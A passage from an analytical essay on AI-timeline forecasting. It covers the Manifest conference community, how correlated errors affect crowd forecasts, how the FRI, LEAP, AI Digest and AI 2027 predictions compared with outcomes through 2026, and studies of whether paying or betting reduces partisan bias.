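
Chen continued to work on Manifold's conference, Manifest. He had thought of it in May 2023 at a meetup for readers of Scott Alexander's blog at Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley. Lighthaven belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong. The forum is the main meeting place of the rationalists, who use probability theory and cognitive science to try to reason more accurately, and many of whom have worried about AI for years.

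About 250 people came to the first Manifest, from 22 to 24 September 2023. The announcement, *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold*, invited everyone in the forecasting, effective altruist and LessWrong communities. According to Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, Chen also spent about a day going through his contacts and inviting interesting people he had met in San Francisco and Berkeley, even if they knew nothing about forecasting. These invitations worked well for the event, which received a median rating of 10 out of 10 on 152 feedback forms. But the attendees were a poor sample of opinion because they were largely people whom Chen knew, read or could reach through his friends.

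Kevin Roose of the New York Times also went to the conference, to see people he called "forecasting nerds". *Prediction markets covered in the NYT podcast "Hard Fork"* excerpts the conversation in which he used the phrase. Prediction markets were still a marginal business in the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023) reports that, on the day of the conference, the federal regulator refused to let Kalshi offer markets on elections.

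Manifest then moved to June and grew. Its organizers planned for 500 to 700 people in 2024 and 500 to 650 in 2026. In both years it ended a ten-day season at Lighthaven. The season began with LessOnline, a festival for bloggers with close ties to LessWrong, followed by several days of shared work and workshops. Visitors could buy a discounted ticket to all three.

Much of the program is unrelated to forecasting. In 2024 people could learn origami, take a yoga class or hear a talk on differentiating discontinuous functions. On the first evening the organizers hold a night market, free to the public, where people have traded books, crafts and the right to choose a baby's middle name. A career fair now runs alongside it. Manifest (2025) listed Polymarket and Kalshi among its sponsors and ran markets on whether each invited guest would attend.

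AI has been a major subject at Manifest since at least 2024. That year's schedule included a talk by Ben Mann of Anthropic on the company's safety policy, an interview with Ajeya Cotra, and a discussion group on *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay predicting very rapid progress. Holly Elmore of PauseAI debated Brian Chau of the group Alliance for the Future on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. In 2025 Manifest advertised a "fight about AI" between Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Kalshi (2024) described the crowd as a mix of effective altruists, "degenerate gamblers", tech founders, "A.I. doomers" and a few furries.

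### The 2024 dispute over speakers

Shortly after the 2024 conference, the Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism. It also reported that FTX's administrators wanted back almost $5 million that had allegedly helped Lightcone buy the property. Lightcone's director, Oliver Habryka, denied that FTX money had paid for it. The Guardian corrected one of several errors that readers found. In Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), an attendee called the report shabby and defended the conference as a gathering of people interested in ideas.

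Other attendees were more critical. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), a pseudonymous attendee enjoyed the events and thought the Guardian article was flawed, but agreed with its main point. The attendee counted eight special guests at Manifest and LessOnline who were associated with eugenics or claims about racial differences, and thought these guests had attracted other people who came mainly for those subjects. A member of the Lighthaven team replied that Lightcone had rented its building to a customer who was free to choose the speakers, but acknowledged that Manifest was by far the keenest of Lighthaven's customers to invite "edgy" people.

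The organizers had defended the guest list before the conference, arguing that forecasters benefit from meeting accomplished people in other fields. When critics objected to one pair of speakers, an organizer said he had spent only a minute or two on their work. He was relying on his co-organizers' opinion of it and on the high ratings attendees had given the pair's panel the year before.

The group seems to admit people for being interesting and willing to argue, and to exclude very few for their opinions. That tolerance should help with AI timelines, because the right answer may well sound absurd. But the critic used a pseudonym out of concern that writing openly might harm future dealings with the rationalist community, while acknowledging that it might make no difference. The guest list probably also kept some people away, so their views on AI were missing from the discussion.

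### What people talked about in 2026

By June 2026 prediction markets had become a multibillion-dollar industry, and Donald Trump Jr., the US president's son, was advising both of the largest exchanges. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't remember whether anyone at Manifest had talked about this. Attendees were discussing AI superforecasters such as Preseen's, and one founder told Alexander that his company's system was beating the stock market by 25%. Metaculus had announced a $120,000 tournament for forecasting bots at the 2024 conference.

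The industry's success was not quite the kind attendees had hoped for. At one Manifest, Hanson said the biggest open question in the field was why so few people wanted prediction markets, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Woodstock for Nerds*. The demand that later appeared was mostly for sports betting, which made up 89% of Kalshi's trading in 2025, Knuppel reports in *p(doom)*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander regretted that his advocacy of prediction markets might have helped make this possible.

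AI was just as hard to avoid at LessOnline the weekend before. nomagicpill (2026) writes in *LessOnline 2026* that conversations about it were never more than five feet away. Some people at the 2025 festival had been reluctant to accept that AGI was coming, but many of them came to accept it at the 2026 festival through conversation and an "osmosis of ideas and general sentiments". AI's continued steady progress since the previous year "also helped a bit".

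This is close to what critics say happens in the Bay Area, and it comes from someone who enjoyed the festival and left more worried about AI. But it is one person's impression, and some of those doing the persuading may have had good evidence, since employees of leading AI labs were at the dinner tables.

### Averaging people who make the same mistakes

A crowd can be more accurate than its members because their errors partly cancel. If one forecaster's date for AGI is four years too early and another's is four years too late, their average is right. But if both are four years too early because they relied on the same essay, their average is also four years too early.

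Suppose each of n forecasters is typically wrong by σ years, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

If σ is five years and the errors of 100 forecasters are unrelated, their average will typically be off by half a year. If ρ is 0.3, it will typically be off by about 2.8 years, about the same as the average of three or four independent forecasters. Even with a million such forecasters, the error would still be about 2.7 years.

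Adding people who think differently helps much more. Four forecasters with unrelated errors, each typically off by five years, would together typically be off by 2.5 years, so they would beat the crowd of 100. Outsiders may know less about AI, but even if each were typically off by ten years, it would take only 14 of them to do better than the 100 insiders, provided that the outsiders were independent of one another.

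The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure errors about the date of AGI until it arrives. The true correlation is probably substantial, since Todd found that almost everyone underestimated AI's recent progress. But critics of the Bay Area worry about the opposite mistake, and people far from California underestimated progress too. Forecasters who live far apart can still make the same errors, since they all look at much the same benchmarks and trend lines.

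AI forecasters may have a worse version of this problem. Alexander asked two of them for the chance that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, which he found encouraging. A human superforecaster, someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments, then gave 5–10%. AI forecasters usually run on one of a few leading models, so two of them can agree because their models were trained on the same text. The superforecaster's estimate was therefore probably better confirmation of the first system's forecast than the second system's was.

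### What members of the community share

The Bay Area forecasters' errors may be correlated for many reasons. They read the same essays, and some work for the same companies. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* attributes the 2023 leak to AI researchers, so at least a few AI researchers use Manifold. One of nomagicpill's conversations at LessOnline was about persuading friends to move within walking distance.

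They also share funders. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen, the founder of Manifest, and Habryka, the head of Lighthaven, compare their plans for AI safety. Habryka wants to improve how donors in the field choose grants, while Chen runs an incubator for software projects. Alexander used Manifund to distribute $1.35 million to 33 projects in a 2024 grant round, though many of those were unrelated to AI. Someone seeking AI safety funding has some reason not to tell these people that AGI is fifty years away.

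It is hard to say how much these ties affect forecasts. No public survey appears to record where traders live, who employs them and when they expect AGI. Manifold told investors that a "significant fraction" of its users came from AI and finance companies, but it gave no figure and wanted to impress them. The attendee who criticized the 2024 speakers thought that most people at the Lighthaven events worked in technology, consulting or finance, but people who travel to a conference may differ from those who trade at home.

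There is also good evidence of disagreement within the community. The 2024 program included a session by Phil Hazelden, who thought the theory behind prediction markets was weak and invited people to change his mind. In another session, Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, and Alexander discussed why people disagree so much about the danger from AI. According to the session's description, even organized attempts at persuasion don't seem to shift many opinions, which would be surprising if people in this community simply absorbed their beliefs from those around them.

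Most of these arguments, however, were about how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. Two people who both expect AGI in 2029 can debate whether to pause or accelerate AI, but their debate would do nothing to correct that date. Manifold's own market on AGI is better evidence of independence. Its average date in May 2026 was 2046, and a community that had talked itself into short timelines should have produced a much earlier one. But the 2046 date conflicted with other markets on the same site, so this evidence isn't very strong either.

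### Can outsiders correct the price?

Anyone who thinks the Berkeley forecasting community is being irrational can open a Manifold account and bet against its regulars, without an invitation to Lighthaven. If the regulars are wrong, the skeptic profits from their mistakes. This is an important advantage over a conference or a group house, where a skeptic who turns out to be right may get only the satisfaction of saying so.

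The real-money exchanges also attract different people. Knuppel interviewed a young trader he calls Cooper, whose four-person firm helps keep trading going on Polymarket. Knuppel, who paraphrases his interviews, writes that Cooper grew up in Oakland and finds Silicon Valley disgusting. Cooper considers prediction markets part of New York finance, and says Silicon Valley ignored them at first because they weren't AI. He went into the business for the money, so what Berkeley rationalists think of him is unlikely to affect his trades.

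But Cooper's firm earns much of its income from bonuses for providing enough trading and from price differences between exchanges, so it isn't necessarily a source of independent opinions about AI. If a contract costs 40 cents on one exchange and 46 on another, a trader can buy on the first and sell on the second without having any view of the question. These trades bring the two prices together, but they don't correct a mistake shared by the people who set them.

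Traders with an independent view can correct a price only in proportion to the money they are willing to risk. If insiders hold most of the money in a market, the price will stay close to what they believe, even when outsiders are right. The outsiders will then win money when the question resolves and have more influence over later prices. That can happen within weeks for a question about next month's model release, but skeptics who bet against AGI by 2030 would have to wait until 2030.

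## Which forecasters were right about AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Bets against AGI by 2030 are still open, but since 2022 several organizations have asked thousands of people for AI forecasts that came due sooner. Todd compared many of these forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it.

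Todd has some stake in this conclusion. In March 2025 he argued in an 80,000 Hours guide that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He also belongs to one of the panels he reviews. But he lists his own errors, and anyone can check most of his figures against the survey organizers' reports.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It had 169 participants, who were superforecasters and subject experts, and 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later happened.

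| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' figure for Olympiad gold was close to Paul Christiano's 8%, and both groups were well below Eliezer Yudkowsky's 16%.

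The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would show that the evidence favors the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models produced all four, so the real figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result, about 3 to 1.

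Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, because superforecasters did better in some areas where technology progressed more slowly than expected. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters seem to expect less from new technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

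Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. However, the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extended trends.

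### Mathematics and coding

Almost nobody expected what happened in mathematics. Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016, and she explains her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts of the first survey's 352 respondents on 32 milestones with progress up to 2023, and judged them "just right" overall.

More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered the latest survey, in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. That was about 28 years too late. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and in November Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

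The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), did somewhat better. It has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025, so it can track how they change their minds. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

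For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd said 7% by the end of 2027, so he did slightly worse than the typical expert. One event doesn't prove that a 10% forecast was wrong, since about a tenth of events given that chance should happen. But LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on other mathematics questions. Only 23% of them expected AI to have saturated the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September.

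Forecasts of coding ability went out of date even faster. In late 2025, experts surveyed by LEAP forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December.

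The forecasts were clearly too low, apparently by five years. But the size of the error is hard to judge because the test set had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no AI had solved before. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems on a set of that size.

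The same thing happened in spring 2026 with METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete, this time at an 80% success rate. The longest such task was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track.

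Todd says he forecast too little progress early on partly because he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He didn't know whether the faster trend would last, but it did. Wiblin cites an index combining about 40 benchmarks, on which progress has been two to three times as fast since September 2024 as in the two years before.

Todd's other mistake was to think of progress in percentage points. Scores on a hard benchmark tend to multiply at first, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who adds two points each time will soon forecast far too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

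### A survey of people with short timelines

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a newsletter about AI progress, asked its readers and followers on X to forecast 2025. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

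If short timelines came mainly from social pressure, one might expect these people to have overestimated progress badly. They didn't.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
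| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey respondents overestimated only one of the five benchmarks, and their FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. Eight months later, Todd and most of the LEAP panel expected AI to do worse at the end of 2026 than the respondents had expected for the end of 2025. The respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organizers updated the reference numbers partway through.

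The survey's respondents were less accurate about danger. They were asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks also rose, but respondents had given that only a 30% chance, even though they were worried about AI as a group. Many had doubted that AI would give useful help to people with only basic training.

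Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421. Her ten predictions for 2026 are a useful test because she gave them probabilities. She chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2).

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by 13 August 2026 AI had managed roughly four of the tasks in her predictions. It had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It could probably make a simple two-hour visual novel, and it had met the spirit of her prediction about a top mathematics paper. It was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't tell whether it could organize a child's birthday party.

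Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But AI had reached four of the ten by mid-August, which is only slightly ahead of the pace needed for five by December, so her original probabilities may turn out to be about right. Her larger errors were in mathematics and in the length of software tasks AI could complete. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

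### Revenue soared, but the economy hardly changed

The AI Digest respondents' largest error was in forecasting revenue. Their starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have brought it to $19.2 billion.

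LEAP's superforecasters made a similar mistake a year later. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies, which he thinks may be slightly too high. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, because customers are unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless.

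The cautious forecasters have been right so far about the wider economy. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. This is compatible with soaring AI revenue, because $100 billion is about a third of one percent of the roughly $30 trillion the US economy produces each year, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad or replaces other spending. AI use at work has grown a little faster than expected. Most LEAP panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

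Forecasters had made this combination of errors before. Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Economic measures matter most to people who want to know whether AI will soon transform the economy, and forecasters who predict benchmark scores well won't necessarily predict those measures well.

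### Predictions by company leaders and other insiders

Company leaders made the most conspicuous overestimates of AI progress. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. During 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". By August 2026 he had moved the date to the end of 2027, and less than four weeks of 2026 now remain.

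In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* counts this as false in the relevant sense. Miles Brundage had expected that by 2025 AI would be capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The same review judges this prediction "likely false".

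Some bold predictions came true. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics, a prediction Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. According to Wiblin, by July 2026 they could often complete software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, though this is measured at METR's 50% success rate.

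Most of the forecasts for 2025 that *2025 in AI predictions* evaluated were too optimistic about AI. This seems to contradict Todd, but the collection consists of predictions that caught someone's attention, and people who make striking claims about next year tend to expect a lot from AI. LEAP asked everyone on its panel the same questions, including people who would never have volunteered a date. A reader who follows AI mainly through famous people's statements will therefore greatly overestimate how much forecasters expect from AI.

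Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will probably take six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction is a fair test of this correction. About sixteen months after he made it, near the end of Todd's range, Anthropic was saying that Claude wrote 80% of its code. That was still somewhat short of the 90% he had predicted, and his prediction was about code in general, not just code at a leading AI company.

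Todd's rule is of little use for longer predictions because it allows so much delay that we can't judge an AGI date until years after it has passed. Musk first predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, about 20 months later. The rule allows up to three times as long, so he could still be right if this happens by spring 2029.

LEAP didn't find that people working in the industry were more optimistic. Across 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers, only 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that insiders as a group believe something outsiders don't. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, and people who agree to answer monthly surveys may be unusually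 careful forecasters.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* described AI progress month by month from 2025 to 2027, so readers could compare it with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this comparison themselves in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction with a number, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. For example, if AI took 16 months to make the progress that the scenario predicted would take 12, the pace would be 75%.

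In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but they thought that method was worse. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Even this might have been too early, because the forecasters expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, although AI's help with research would speed progress up.

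A score of 65–75% is good for a scenario as aggressive as *AI 2027*. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But most of the predictions that could be graded were about the period before AI takes over AI research, and *AI 2027* is famous for its predictions about what happens after that.

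In November 2026 the same group said that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later.

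They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. That is a big change to base largely on one estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and the group would have much less reason to move its dates.

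### Why accuracy about benchmarks says little about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute used its 2022 tournament to test whether people who were right about 2025 had different views on long-term risks, which might help show whose forecasts of AGI and extinction to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 answered questions and compared their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the least accurate, and the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. This is a weak test for AI in particular, because many of the questions were about energy or weapons and accuracy varied little between the main groups.

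The AI Digest survey, which was mostly about AI, had a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Forecasters with short and long timelines can do equally well because many of them agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil as an example of someone who could expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines. In 2025, Matthew Barnett predicted that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until around 2029, but that US economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year up to then. If his forecast and *AI 2027* both implied that the scenario would look right in 2026, the scenario's good score can't help us choose between them.

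Benchmark results are still evidence about timelines. Someone who had long timelines because he thought AI would be bad at mathematics until the 2050s no longer has that reason for them. Superforecasters seem to have learned from their errors. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its members to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. By then, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

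Both groups expect AGI much later than people in San Francisco commonly do. LEAP defines AGI, roughly, as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work in every field, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and superforecasters expect it in 2047.

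The 2050 figure assumes that AGI will arrive this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. On the same assumption, the expert gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which would happen around 2057.

Small changes in a question can shift forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. When the question was about the full automation of every occupation instead, the median was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring.

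LEAP's organizers also misdescribed one of their results at first. They reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer, but they had actually asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* compared this to an election, in which a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report.

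The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. That second result would give people who put the chance of AGI at one in ten no reason to think they were wrong.

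## Whether betting corrects beliefs or signals membership

When a question resolves in 2030, people who were wrong will correct their beliefs only if they are willing to change their minds. Advocates of betting hope that having a stake makes people more willing to do so. Critics predict different behavior because they suspect that a bet mainly shows that the bettor belongs to a community that admires bettors.

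If betting corrects beliefs, we would expect people to tone down their claims before staking money on them, stake more when they are more confident, and revise their views when they lose. They should also look for opponents outside their own circle, where disagreement is widest and the expected profit is largest. If betting signals group membership, stakes should stay small, bettors should care more about publicity than about the payout, and their peers should respect them for betting whether they win or lose.

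The size of the stake matters because an exaggerator's expected loss grows with it. Someone who bets at odds that imply p, but privately believes q, expects to lose (p − q) × S when the two sides stake S between them. If being seen to bet is worth V dollars to him, he still comes out ahead as long as

p − q < V / S.

A bettor who values the publicity from a $2,000 bet at $200 can overstate his credence by almost 10 percentage points and still expect to come out ahead. If the publicity is worth the same but $300,000 is at stake, he can overstate it by less than a tenth of a point.

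The same public bet can both correct beliefs and signal membership, because the value of the publicity may depend on the result. Suppose a bettor's peers will think better of him if he wins and worse of him if he loses, and each change is worth $1,000 to him. His reputation then works like an extra even-money bet of $1,000, which gives him more reason to avoid claims he doubts. An audience weakens that incentive only if it gives winners and losers the same credit. Almost everyone who bets publicly wants an audience, so it is more useful to ask what the audience rewards than whether the bettor wants one.

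### Paying people for accurate answers

No experiment seems to have tested these hypotheses on AI timelines, but political scientists have studied a similar problem with American voters. In 1988, a national survey asked whether unemployment had improved since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have believed that unemployment was no better, or they may just have disliked giving Reagan the credit.

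Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tried to separate the two explanations by paying for accuracy. In their first experiment, a control group answered factual questions about politics without this incentive, while other respondents improved their chances of winning an Amazon gift card with each correct answer. The incentive shrank the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. In a second experiment, some people could also earn a smaller sum by admitting that they didn't know, and the gap shrank by about 80%. Apparently, many people had knowingly been guessing in their party's favor.

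Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) goes slightly too far in taking the experiments as evidence that respondents didn't believe what they had been saying. On that reading, the payment is a small tax on bullshit, in Tabarrok's sense. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, point out that a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may infer that it is high because a Republican is president. A payment can make her think harder and give a different answer, even if she believed her first one.

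Prior and colleagues ran two national surveys, completed by 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each asked five questions about subjects such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to stop people from looking up the answers. Some respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004, or $2 in 2008. In the 2008 survey, another third of respondents were not paid for accuracy but saw a message about how important accurate answers were to the research. Both the payments and the message significantly reduced partisan differences in the answers.

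The message worked without threatening anyone with a loss, which complicates the case for betting. Some of the discipline that Tabarrok attributes to a stake may come from telling people that the question is serious.

A study of forecasts is a closer match to bets about AI. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in September 2024 to predict inflation over the following year. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump took office, they asked 1,017 people, about half of whom had answered the first time. Some participants would receive a fixed $4 a year later, and others would receive up to $10, depending on the accuracy of their forecasts.

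Among people who were not paid for accuracy, inflation forecasts shifted with control of the presidency. Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% before the election to 11.62% after the inauguration, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%, meaning they expected prices to fall. Offering a few dollars for accuracy, payable a year later, reduced the difference between the two parties' forecasts by about 70%, and their averages no longer differed significantly. The remaining difference was concentrated among people who were pessimistic about the economy, and Rholes and Wabitsch think these people believed what they said.

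Payments don't always have such a large effect. Rholes and Wabitsch cite a 2021 study by Peterson and Iyengar in which payments reduced partisan differences by only a third. Its topics included voter fraud in the 2016 election and the claim that Barack Obama had Trump wiretapped. Partisans may sincerely disagree about such things, in which case paying them to be accurate only gives them a reason to repeat what they already believe.

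These experiments make it plausible that people exaggerate how short or long their AI timelines are when nothing depends on the answer, but they don't show by how much. Most respondents had probably given little thought to next year's inflation, while many people who believe in short timelines have changed careers because of that belief. People who were merely cheering for AI would probably have overestimated its benchmark scores, but the AI Digest's readers mostly didn't.

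The participants also answered in private, where money made them less partisan. That result is a good argument for scored surveys and anonymous trading, but a weaker one for public wagers, which give people both a reason to be accurate and an audience to impress.

### A month of bets on the climate

Payments can change what people say in a survey without changing what they think afterwards. Cerf, Matz and Maciver (2023), in *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, tested whether several weeks of betting had a more lasting effect. Their first study had 143 American participants, about half of whom didn't believe the world was warming. Half of the believers and half of the non-believers received $20 to trade on questions such as whether October's average high temperature in the Northern Hemisphere would exceed 20°C. The rest only answered surveys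 before and after the trading period.

On average, trading had no effect on how worried people were about climate change. But participants who won more of their bets became more worried, and those who did badly became less worried. This was equally true of believers and skeptics.

Winning money should not have mattered if people were learning about the climate from events, because everyone in the market could see the same temperatures and storms. Cerf and colleagues acknowledge that winning bets on any subject might have had the same effect, since their control group had no task between the surveys.

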